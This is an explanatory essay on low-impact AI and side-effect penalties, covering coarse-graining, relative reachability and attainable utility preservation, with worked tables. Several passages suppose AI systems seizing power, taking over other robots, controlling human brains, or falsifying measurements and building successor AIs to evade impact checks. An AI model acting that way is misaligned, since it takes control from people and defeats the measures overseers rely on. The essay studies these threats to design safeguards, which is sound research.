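# Avoiding side effects in powerful AI: recognising which effects of an action are morally neutral

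## What a side effect is, and what "neutral" could mean

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI causes that isn't needed to achieve its goal. A goal specifies only a small part of the world, so any AI that acts will cause many side effects. Some do harm, a few do good, and most make no difference that anyone would care about. One family of safety proposals calls for low-impact agents, which are AIs that change as little as possible beyond what their job requires. An effect is neutral if it makes the world neither better nor worse by the values of the people concerned. The case for building low-impact agents rests largely on the hope that neutral effects are easier to recognise than good ones.

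Two examples are common in the literature. One is the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, which Disney filmed in *Fantasia* (1940). Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the water keeps coming. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, told the magazine Nautilus that the trouble is that the broom does its task too well, not that it has a will of its own. In a 2017 MIRI talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares treats the enchantment as a computer program with a scoring function. Suppose the score is 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything else, so that flooding the floor doesn't lower it. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article, suggests that many brooms might then keep pouring because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron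 is full.

The other example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. The robot takes the straight path and breaks the vase, though it could have gone round. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, used this case on the podcast AXRP to define a side effect as an impact "that's unnecessary for achieving its objective".

Under Krakovna's definition, an effect is a side effect only if the job could have been done without it. If the vase filled the only doorway, breaking it would be a necessary part of the job. Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, draws the same distinction from law and philosophy, on the principle that whoever intends a result also intends the steps it requires. Ashton calls this the omelette requirement. Side effects are then the consequences that are neither intended outcomes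 nor steps required to reach them.

Ashton also objects to the term "side effect", because it implies that a harm was unintended and so tacitly lowers the responsibility for it. But an actor can be legally responsible for unintended harm through knowledge (they were almost certain of it), recklessness (they foresaw it and carried on) or negligence (a reasonable person would have foreseen it). A lack of intent therefore does not excuse a company that knows its robots break vases.

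Side effects can also be large. Krakovna describes an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible, and she counts this as a side effect. Taken literally, that goal requires using the Earth, so the example works only if "objective" means what the designers wanted. This supports another of Ashton's points, that nobody can tell which effects are side effects without knowing the purpose.

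### What happens to things the objective leaves out

Most of the technical work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect points. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is and whether a vase is intact. An *action* takes the world from one state to the next, sometimes partly by chance, and researchers usually include a "do nothing" action. *Reward* is the number of points that a state or action brings. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible.

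Suppose the robot gets 10 points for reaching the far side of the room and loses 1 for each step. The path through the vase takes four steps and earns 6 points, while the path around it takes six steps and earns 4. The reward is the same whether the vase is broken or whole, so the robot goes straight through. Leaving the vase out of the reward has the same result as giving it a value of zero, even though nobody told the robot that vases are worthless. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called this implicit indifference in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and pointed out that an agent with such an objective may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task.

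A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But a room contains many other things an AI could damage, such as electrical sockets it could short out and walls. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. Designers can usually write the task part, because they have been thinking about the task, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong.

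Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because they tend to disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. People have put their furniture where they want it, so a random rearrangement will probably be worse. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) builds a learning method on this observation, treating the state of a place where people have been acting for some time as evidence about what they want. If a vase in a busy room is unbroken, for example, somebody has probably been taking care not to break it.

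This is a reason to be suspicious of change in general, and a good one in homes and offices. But it does not identify which changes are harmful, and it is weaker where nobody chose the present state of affairs, as with a patient's tumour.

### From the frame problem to the impact penalty

An earlier form of the problem appeared in logic, where John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, one cannot deduce from these rules by logic alone that the object is still blue, because neither rule says that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. One can add a statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged,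 but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N statements. Researchers wanted a general rule instead, by which a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary, and they have more or less solved this technical version of the problem.

Designers who worry about an AI breaking vases face a similar list, except that theirs says what an action *should* leave alone. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett illustrates the difficulty of such lists with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but fails to work out that the bomb, which is on the same wagon, will come too. The second starts deducing every consequence of pulling the wagon, and is still proving something about the number of wheel turns when the bomb explodes. The designers teach the third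 to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it sits outside the room ruling out thousands of them one at a time until the bomb goes off. An AI that had to inspect each effect of its actions to certify it as neutral would have much the same problem.

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) moved from predicting side effects to preventing them. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable files. They proposed two constraints for planning programs. Under "dont-disturb", no action in the plan may make a protected condition false, even if the agent must refuse an order. The weaker constraint, "restore", requires the agent to undo any such change by the end, for instance by recompressing files it had to open, but a direct order takes precedence. Both constraints compare the results with the state of the world when the command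 arrived, so the agent need not fix problems that already existed. The software agent could still delete a file after backing it up to tape. But a person had to specify which conditions to protect, and the planner assumed that it had complete information and that nothing else changed the world.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017, though the paper is dated 2015), Armstrong and Levinstein sought a general definition of low impact to replace a list of prohibitions. They observed that such a list has to grow with the AI's power, from "don't kill anyone" to "don't imprison people" and so on. A general definition, if one existed, would make many otherwise unsafe goals safe. Amodei and colleagues then included side effects among five practical research problems for machine learning. They argued that knocking over furniture is probably bad for a wide variety of tasks, so a solution might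 carry over from one task to another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included an early test, a small box-pushing puzzle similar to Sokoban, in which the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner it can never leave.

Arbital describes the hope behind all this work, which is that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. "Bad" and "important" are more complicated because they depend on many details specific to humans.

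### The basic formula

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the proposal as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ, the penalty strength, sets how heavily impact counts against success. The AI maximises U. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have an upper limit that is not too hard to approach, and R to have no upper limit, so that an AI could not justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

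In the vase example, let R be 1 for a broken vase plus 0.5 for the robot's own change of place, since R counts wanted changes along with unwanted ones. The totals then look like this:

| Option | u | R | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 4 | U if μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | −9 |
| Round the vase | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase when the penalty is weak, goes around it when the penalty is between μ = 2 and μ = 8, and never sets out when the penalty is very strong.

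To use the formula, designers must make three choices, which Lindner and colleagues treat separately. The first is the baseline, the state or course of events with which the AI's results are compared. Amodei and colleagues noted that with the most obvious baseline, the world as it was at the start, an agent would resist every change, including those caused by nature and other people. The second is the measure of difference, which turns the gap between result and baseline into a number. This number can depend on how the scene is described. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature of the room or as a constant source of change. The third is μ, and a safe value is harder to find for a powerful AI than it appears from the table.

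In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add the AI's model of the world, which the formula leaves implicit. The AI uses this imperfect model to predict both what it will cause and what would have happened otherwise, so mistakes in the model become mistakes in R.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

"Neutral" can mean that nothing changed physically, as when a robot walks round a vase and leaves it where it was. That standard is sensible for one object over a few minutes, but no action meets it for the world as a whole. Arbital's example is the twitch of a thumb, which sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually exert infinitesimal forces on atoms at the other side of the galaxy.

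Asking for *few* changes does not help much either, because the number of changes depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Switching the fridge off then changes every particle in the universe. Clearly this change should not count, but it is much less clear what principle excludes it.

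A more useful meaning of "neutral" is that something changed and nobody cares. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. This meaning requires information about people, which the physical one does not. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions give off harmless oxygen and others give off poison. If the poisonous reaction produces less waste by mass, the AI receives a smaller penalty for choosing it. Researchers call such a measure value-agnostic, because its definition contains no information about what people care about.

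"Neutral" can also mean that good and bad changes cancel out. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then, to keep its impact low, holds annual deaths worldwide at the number there would have been without the cure. The cured patients live, but other people die in their place. Hardly anyone would call that neutral, because whether the changes sum to zero depends on what one counts and on whether one person's gain can offset another's loss. The president's atoms are a neutral effect by the values of the people concerned, but changes that cancel out are neutral only if those people would accept the trade.

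So the central question is whether an AI, or the people who design it, can recognise neutral effects without first solving the harder problem of saying what is good. Researchers have defended four views:

- An AI's impact is measurable as change in the world, provided that the measure covers enough well-chosen features of it.
- Low impact means leaving options open, so that an action counts as harmless when it does not alter what is possible afterwards.
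- Nobody can define neutrality without human values, because only those values separate the changes that matter from the rest.
- An AI can learn which effects are neutral, from people's judgements or from the way they have arranged their surroundings, and can ask when it is unsure.

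## The view that low impact can be measured as change in the world

Some researchers think designers could limit an AI's impact while telling it very little about what people value. The AI would predict two futures, one with itself in it and one without, and would prefer plans that keep the two alike. If the comparison covered enough of the world, a disaster would show up as a large difference, even if no one had thought to forbid it.

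### Why "fewer effects" might be simpler than "no bad effects"

The hope that low impact has a simple core goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who lists "low impact" among his inventions in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. Arbital describes the world as a long list of variables, each with a current value. An AI that changes fewer of them is less likely to damage one that matters, even one its designers forgot to protect.

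A list of prohibitions also goes out of date when the AI gains new abilities. The designers of an office robot might forbid it to break furniture or spill liquids. If a later model can also log in to the company's computers, nothing on that list protects the files. A general penalty on changing things would cover the files as soon as the robot could affect them.

Arbital describes two ways the hope could come true. Someone might find a formula for low impact that survives several years of attempts to find flaws in it. Or an AI might learn from examples to make low-impact plans, even though nobody could write down the rule it had learned. The second is more nerve-racking because people would be trusting a rule they couldn't inspect.

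Yudkowsky is more doubtful in his later writing. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a list of design principles taken from his fiction, includes low impact but warns that the idea is much easier to name than to express in mathematics. Designers have to define "impact" before they know which concepts the AI will use in its learned model of the world. The intuition remains, though, that flooding a workshop changes many things that most ways of filling a cauldron do not.

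In *0. CAST*, Max Harms argues that the simple core concept is corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, and that low impact follows from it. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose designing large AI models around that single aim.

### Two worlds that differ by one signal

Armstrong and Levinstein tried to express the original hope mathematically. Their baseline is the world in which the AI is never turned on. That world must have some chance of happening, so they imagine that the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which very occasionally blocks it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and not-X is the event that the gas blocks it. The AI has low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given not-X. Designers who want to use the AI can make X almost certain, and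 the comparison still works because the probability of rain given not-X, for example, doesn't depend on how likely not-X was.

Armstrong and Levinstein would also seal the AI in a box to keep anyone from noticing whether it is running, so that news of its existence does not itself change the world. People usually propose boxes for a different purpose, to stop an AI from acting.

The baseline does not have to be a good world. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, this literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. A world with the AI off still contains wars, and an AI that ended one would have a large impact.

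Low impact can't be measured by comparing exact descriptions of the world with and without the AI running. A description that covers every atom includes whether the AI is running, so no such description is possible in both cases. The two futures therefore count as completely different even if the AI does nothing.

### Sorting worlds by billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's main answer is coarse-graining, which means treating worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen set of variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would use millions or billions of these. Each combination of values is a *cell*, and all the worlds with that combination belong to it. A cell can contain some worlds where the AI is running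 and others where it is off, so its probability can be above zero in both cases. The penalty is the largest difference in probability for any cell:

R = max |P(cell given X) − P(cell given not-X)|.

In an invented example, an AI has the goal of making 1,000 paperclips, and its designers have chosen three variables, each with two values: air pressure in Dhaka (high or low), the Shanghai index (up or down) and night-time light at the South Pole (normal or bright). If the AI stays off, air pressure and the index are each equally likely to take either value, and the South Pole has a 10 per cent chance of being bright. The variables are independent of one another.

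Under the quiet plan, the AI buys some wire and bends it, and the index's chance of closing up rises from 50 to 51 per cent. Under the sweeping plan, it covers Antarctica with factories and wrecks the world economy. The chance of a bright South Pole is then 99 per cent, and the chance that the index closes down is 95 per cent. Dhaka's air pressure stays equally likely to be high or low under both plans, so each row of the table stands for two cells with identical figures, one for each pressure.

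| South Pole, Shanghai | AI off | Quiet plan | Difference | Sweeping plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, up | 0.225 | 0.2295 | 0.0045 | 0.00025 | 0.22475 |
| Normal, down | 0.225 | 0.2205 | 0.0045 | 0.00475 | 0.22025 |
| Bright, up | 0.025 | 0.0255 | 0.0005 | 0.02475 | 0.00025 |
| Bright, down | 0.025 | 0.0245 | 0.0005 | 0.47025 | 0.44525 |

R is 0.0045 for the quiet plan and about 0.445 for the sweeping one, roughly a hundred times as much. If the paperclips are worth 1 and μ is 10, the quiet plan scores 0.955, the sweeping plan scores about −3.45, and doing nothing scores 0. The AI therefore chooses the quiet plan and bends wire, without needing to be told that a ruined economy is bad.

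R is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty with no upper limit. μ therefore has to be larger than the best possible score for the task, or a complete upheaval might still be worth the penalty. A limit also has an advantage, because an AI with an unlimited penalty could spend all its effort on reducing the tiny probability of some enormous impact. Arbital describes this danger, and Yudkowsky's fictional list avoids it by requiring a bounded penalty.

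The other feature is a bigger problem, because R can be tiny even when a plan disturbs every variable. Suppose there are 100 independent variables, each with a 50 per cent chance of going either way while the AI is off, and a plan makes one outcome of each 90 per cent likely. The likeliest cell now has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003. Every cell was far less likely before, so R is also about 0.00003, which is less than the three-variable R for bending wire. With billions of variables, R is large only if the AI fixes the world so firmly that a single cell becomes probable.

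An earlier post by Armstrong, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, has a version that avoids this fault by adding up the differences over all the cells instead of taking the largest. In the three-variable case, the totals are 0.02 for the quiet plan and 1.78 for the sweeping one, out of a possible 2. With 100 variables, the sweeping plan's total is very close to 2. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum only as an example and said that softer versions could work as well, so coarse-graining doesn't depend on taking the maximum.

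### Why the variables need not matter to anyone

Armstrong and Levinstein claim that a measure of impact can include variables hardly anyone cares about, such as how fast Io rotates, because the variables are there to detect power. An AI that set out to turn the planet into paperclips would need energy, materials, money and the obedience or absence of people. It could not get all of these without disturbing some of the variables, if they are numerous and varied enough. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that the moon's disappearance would be a high impact even for people who care nothing about the moon itself, because of everything else that would follow.

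The variables don't have to be precise either. Nobody has to measure them, since the AI estimates their probabilities from its own model of the world. The "closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange" can mean the signal on a certain wire. In a world with no stock exchange the wire might carry noise, but that world still falls into some cell. Defining one variable in a billion slightly wrongly is less dangerous than defining a goal slightly wrongly, because the other variables still constrain the AI. An AI told to maximise a slightly wrong definition of "happiness" may produce something horrible.

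Each variable also makes evasion harder, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once. It can't escape them by building a second AI to do the work, because, as Naiff and Goel note, a measure of this kind depends only on the state of the world, regardless of who or what changed it. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* contains the related idea of checking distant matter, such as an asteroid or the Earth's core, for signs of the AI's influence.

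Armstrong conceded in the earlier post that the method isn't foolproof. An AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping every country's GDP on its expected course, or it could falsify the measurements. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it from taking control in the first place. They are betting that an AI whose reward stops at a thousand paperclips would lose more from such a scheme than it could gain.

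One commenter on the post thought the bet was a bad one because an AI with a huge penalty to minimise would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back on to its expected path. Another replied that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task is worth at most 1, no plan with a penalty above 1 is better than staying idle. The designers then need a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and gives some useful plan a smaller one. This reply is sound provided that idleness itself has a small penalty, which is doubtful if even an idle AI disturbs the weather.

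### Comparisons without a list of measurements

Armstrong and Levinstein also looked for measures of impact that don't rely on things like air pressure. One starts from an observation in Armstrong's earlier post. If a superintelligent AI is about to cover the universe with smiley faces, its goal is the most important fact about the future, and who becomes the next US president hardly matters. But if an AI has low impact, learning that it was turned on should tell you little about how the future will go.

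To make "how the future will go" precise, they use a large set of utility functions. A utility function gives each possible world a number for how good it is by one standard, such as the number of living whales or the average income in Peru. For each function, the AI calculates the expected value given X and given not-X, then repeats this while assuming various other facts about the world. R is the largest difference it finds. A plan that kills the whales has a high R because it greatly changes the expected value of the whale function, even if no other function in the set depends on whales.

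This approach is attractive because designers don't have to know which function is right. They only need a set that includes everything people might care about, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself could propose one. But the set cannot include everything. According to one answer in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion among researchers, value-agnostic measures will mostly respond to things like heat and the positions of air molecules. An AI that cannot perceive individual molecules would be less prone to this, because worlds that differ only in their molecules would look the same to it. Someone must also put the functions on a common scale, since multiplying one by a thousand makes its difference a thousand times larger.

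Another of their measures treats an AI as low-impact if it is undetectable. If nothing in today's world indicates whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same test to the AI, for example 50 years after it was turned on. The aim is that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, examining the world at that time, couldn't work out whether the AI had ever been turned on.

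In practice, an ideal reasoner with all the data might always be able to tell whether the AI had acted. The proposal is therefore to give the reasoner a random sample of the data and enlarge it until the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. If an AI had rebuilt the world, it would leave traces everywhere, and a tiny sample would be enough. The formula sets R equal to the share of the data that the reasoner needs. This is the wrong way round for a penalty, because the share is larger for an AI that leaves fewer traces. Using one minus the share would fix this.

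A deeper difficulty is that undetectable effects need not be neutral. If an AI caused a stranger a week of severe pain that left no trace 50 years later, the measure would give that week no weight, even though it was bad for the stranger.

The most abstract proposal ignores what the possible worlds contain and compares only the shapes of two probability distributions over them, one with the AI and one without. Probability is spread over many different outcomes without a powerful AI, but an unrestrained one may concentrate most of it on the few that suit its goal. Comparing the distributions' averages, spreads and peaks might reveal this.

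The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the standard tool for comparing distributions. It takes the logarithm of each world's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second, then averages these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities. If a world is possible under the first distribution but impossible under the second, the calculation divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. This always happens here, because the worlds where the AI is off have zero probability given X. Every plan therefore receives an infinite penalty, so the AI has no reason to prefer one plan to another. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest other divergences that stay finite, but leave open whether they would work.

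Coarse-graining makes the divergence finite, provided that every cell is possible in both cases. In the paperclip example, the quiet plan diverges from the baseline by about 0.0002 and the sweeping plan by about 2.7. But coarse-graining requires a list of variables, which the abstract approach was meant to avoid. Without such a list, two distributions can have the same shape but describe very different futures. For example, a 50% chance of each of two parties winning an election has the same shape as a 50% chance of each of two kinds of machine rule.

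### Low impact and low side effects

*Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) distinguishes the two aims in its title. Both can be measured by adding up weighted changes from a baseline across a huge number of variables, but the weights differ. Suppose an AI working on a cure for cancer makes Venus one degree warmer. An AI designed to avoid harmful side effects should give this change little weight, since most people would happily accept a slightly warmer Venus in return for the cure. For a low-impact AI, the same change is a disaster, because only an immensely powerful AI could alter a planet's temperature, so the change means that containment has failed.

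This is the strongest argument for a measure that contains little information about values. The measure gives weight to Venus because heating a planet takes a lot of power, regardless of how much anyone likes Venus.

The baselines also differ. A low-impact AI can match its baseline by doing nothing. An AI that aims at low side effects might have as its baseline an ideal world, with cancer cured and nothing terrible done, which it may be unable to reach. It then has to choose how to fall short, and people may not like its choice. In Armstrong's example, an AI takes control of everyone's brain. It incurs a small penalty on a variable such as the amount of metal in people's heads, then directs human behaviour so that all the other variables match the ideal.

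The safer baseline comes close to requiring no impact at all. Armstrong accepts that designers would need special exceptions to get any useful work out of such an AI.

### Where values enter

The argument from power works better for catastrophes than for small harms. An AI that seized the world's industry would probably disturb thousands of variables, even if none were chosen with industry in mind. But Armstrong and Levinstein begin with an AI whose goal is to cure one woman's cancer, and which could achieve it by killing her. Her death would have no noticeable effect on Dhaka's air pressure or the Shanghai index, and given not-X she might have died of the cancer anyway. To protect her, the designers have to add a variable for whether she is alive, and they would add it because they care about her.

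Even for catastrophes, choosing variables takes some judgement. An AI could control every government on Earth without affecting Jupiter's moon Io, so planetary variables would detect vast engineering projects but not a political takeover. Choosing variables that would reveal a takeover requires knowledge of how power works, which is mostly factual. How finely to divide a variable, or how much a change in it should count, is harder to settle by facts alone. Naiff and Goel conclude that human values must determine which features count, and they cite an example in which a tiny shift in the Earth's orbit counts for more than the death of everyone on Earth.

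Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a small working version of the comparison in *SafeLife 1.0*, and it shows the same dependence. Their world is a grid of living and dead cells that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which the number of living neighbours determines whether a cell lives. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Nearby green patterns do not affect its score.

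To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley sampled 1,000 states of the grid after the agent had finished and 1,000 from a copy in which it had never acted. They calculated how often each type of cell appeared at each place in the two samples. The score is the earth mover's distance between these two sets of frequencies, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a pattern one square adds little to the score, while creating a new one adds as much as bringing it from far away. The agents they trained were good at earning points and tended to cause large side effects.

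The distance calculation contains no information about values, but the benchmark's safety score counts only green cells. Green patterns are fragile, whereas certain yellow ones grow back after a disturbance, and Wainwright and Eckersley decided that a safe agent should avoid damaging the fragile ones. They knew that building this choice into training would be cheating, since the agent is supposed to avoid side effects without knowing which ones the test will count.

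Taylor et al. (2016) suggest that the features could come from the AI's own model of the world instead of being picked by hand. This would remove the designers' preferences from the choice of features, but it would not distinguish the changes people want from those they don't. Taylor et al. give the example of an AI that builds a house for someone. Living there would change the owner's life and the local economy, so the AI could reduce its measured impact by building the house and keeping the owner out.

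Some later designs measure something other than the state of the world. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes the low-impact part of its design from attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in what the AI could achieve.

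## The view that low impact means leaving options open

A measure that compares the world with and without the AI needs a list of things to compare. Other researchers instead compare what an agent could still do after an action with what it could have done otherwise. On this view, breaking a vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it any more. Moving the vase ten centimetres to the left is neutral, however many atoms change place, because everyone's options stay the same.

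### Effects that matter to almost any agent

The philosophical case for this view comes mainly from Alexander Turner, who developed it as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Turner starts by asking why some events strike people as a big deal. In *Deducing Impact* (2019), Turner gives the example of a traffic jam, which is a big deal to commuters who are late but hardly matters to anyone else. The cars are in the same places for everyone, so the difference must come from what each person wants. Turner concludes that an event's impact on someone is the change it makes in their ability to get what they want.

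He then distinguishes two kinds of impact with a story about robots on a distant planet that value only collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian, the robots would lose everything they care about, but people on Earth wouldn't mind. If someone were torturing humans on another distant planet, people on Earth would be horified, but the robots would be indifferent. Turner says such events have *value impact*, because they matter only to agents with particular values. An asteroid hitting the Earth also has *objective impact*, because it ruins the prospects of almost any agent there, including a visiting pebble collector, which couldn't collect pebbles if it were dead. Many events have both kinds of impact. A promotion has value impact for someone who wanted the job, and objective impact because the extra money is useful for almost any purpose.

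Turner thinks designers can measure objective impact without knowing human values. If an event harms the prospects of nearly every goal, designers can detect the harm by checking a few goals chosen at random. Detecting value impact, however, requires a description of what people value. Turner also expects the worst events to have objective impact, because he argues that a real catastrophe destroys people's ability to pursue most goals, while more benign events do not.

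The approach also depends less on how one describes the world. Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as big to readers who had forgotten everything they know about what matter is made of. Conversely, rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would greatly change the state of the universe without changing anyone's prospects. An agent's model of the world therefore doesn't need the correct list of particles and objects, as long as it can represent the things that goals are about.

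One reader asked whether an event must affect half of all possible agents, a tenth, or one in ten thousand to count as objective impact. A possible answer is that natural events affect either very few kinds of agent or nearly all of them. This is plausible for an asteroid but less so for a spilled pot of paint, which affects every goal that involves the floor and hardly any others.

Another critic imagined people whose goal is that nobody ever causes an instance of extreme suffering. An AI that caused one would have done something irreparable by their values, even if everybody could still do whatever they could do before. Turner replied that an impact measure is meant only to ensure that people can recover from the bad things an agent does, not to prevent every bad act. This is a large concession if the aim is to recognise neutral effects, because an effect that leaves all options open may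 still be terrible for someone, as the torture on the far-off planet is.

### Counting the states an action puts out of reach

The simplest way to protect options is to penalise whatever the agent cannot undo. This works badly for jobs that require something irreversible. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and after the first egg it can never return to the starting state. It has then incurred the whole penalty, so it receives no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

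Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that registers how much an action has ruled out. It starts from the reachability of one state, y, from another, x:

R(x; y) = γ^N.

N is the number of moves the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is at most 1, with values below 1 making distant states count for less. If γ is 0.99, a state ten moves away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, every state the agent can get to has a reachability of 1, however far away it is.

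Now take the state the agent is in, s, and the baseline state, s′. For each state y in the environment, the loss is the amount by which y is harder to reach from s than from s′. If y is easier to reach from s, the loss is zero. Relative reachability is the average of these losses over all the states:

d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The formula sets each gain to zero before adding up, so the agent cannot offset closing off some states by opening up others. A measure of the agent's total control over the future would not detect such exchanges. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that destroys a vase but saves a dish of sushi may have as much control over its surroundings as before, though it can no longer do anything with the vase.

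The box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows why the size of the loss matters. The shortest route traps a box in a corner, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the right. The agent can push the box back from the right, but ends up on the other side of it, so it can't restore the starting state exactly after either push.

Suppose the puzzle has ten states, all reachable under the baseline, and γ is 1. Pushing the box into the corner makes six of them unreachable, and pushing it sideways along a wall makes two unreachable.

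| Push | States lost | Penalty for irreversibility | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the corner | 6 of 10 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Along the wall | 2 of 10 | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the goal is worth 50 points, the agent loses 1 point per move, and the corner route takes five moves while the wall route takes seven. The agent then scores 45 points by the corner and 43 by the wall before subtracting the penalty, which for simplicity applies only once. With the penalty for irreversibility, the totals are 45 − μ and 43 − μ, where μ is the penalty strength. The corner route always scores two points more, so the agent takes it until μ passes 45, when it prefers to stay where it is. With relative reachability, the totals are 45 − 0.6μ and 43 − 0.2μ, so the agent chooses the wall route when μ is between 5 and 215.

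The formula gives every state equal weight, so a state in which the box is one square further left counts as much as any other. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value access to some states much more than to others. They suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback, but the measure would then no longer be value-agnostic.

### From reachable states to attainable goals

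Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. The agent does not pursue these, but it estimates how well it could. For auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(a) be the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a now and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty for a is the sum of the changes compared with doing nothing, divided by the total the agent could attain if it did nothing:

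penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing).

The agent maximises its task reward minus μ times this penalty. Relative reachability is a special case that has one auxiliary goal for each state and penalises only losses.

Turner and colleagues argue that protecting arbitrary goals tends to protect the one people care about, because an action that makes one goal easier or harder to achieve often does the same to others. For example, expensive factory equipment can make many kinds of widget, so a robot that breaks it sets back many goals, probably including the one the designers failed to specify correctly. If the equipment is intact when the designers notice their mistake, they can correct the robot's instructions and little is lost.

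In a made-up example, a factory robot has to deliver a parcel, and its auxiliary goals are to keep the floor clean, stack pallets and build widgets. It can drive straight through some pots of paint, go round them using a little more battery, or take control of the factory's other robots and have them help. The table lists how well the robot could do at each auxiliary goal after each action, then the penalty and the total for μ = 1.

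| Action | Clean floor | Stack pallets | Build widgets | Penalty | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the paint | 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Drive round the paint | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Take over the other robots | 9 | 14 | 7 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.70 |

A single auxiliary goal involving the floor was enough to make the robot go around the paint, even though no one told it that spilling paint is bad.

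Dividing by 20 makes the unit of reward irrelevant. If the designers multiplied the rewards for all three auxiliary goals by 100, the penalties would stay the same. But the designers still have to put the goals on a common scale, as they would with Armstrong and Levinstein's set of utility functions.

AUP also measures what the *agent* can do, while Turner's account of impact concerns what people can do. He used the agent's abilities as a stand-in because people's are much harder to formalise. But a robot that locks someone in a cupboard and keeps the key can still do nearly everything it could before, so AUP may penalise it only slightly, even though the person inside has lost almost every option.

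### Why gains count as well as losses

AUP penalises an agent for becoming more capable as well as less, and the last row of the table shows why. Taking over the other robots improves the robot's prospects for all three auxiliary goals, so a penalty for losses alone would be zero. The robot's total would then be 1.2, and it would choose the takeover. Money, energy, computing power and control over others are useful for almost any goal, so acquiring them raises the value an agent can attain for nearly all goals, and AUP penalises that increase.

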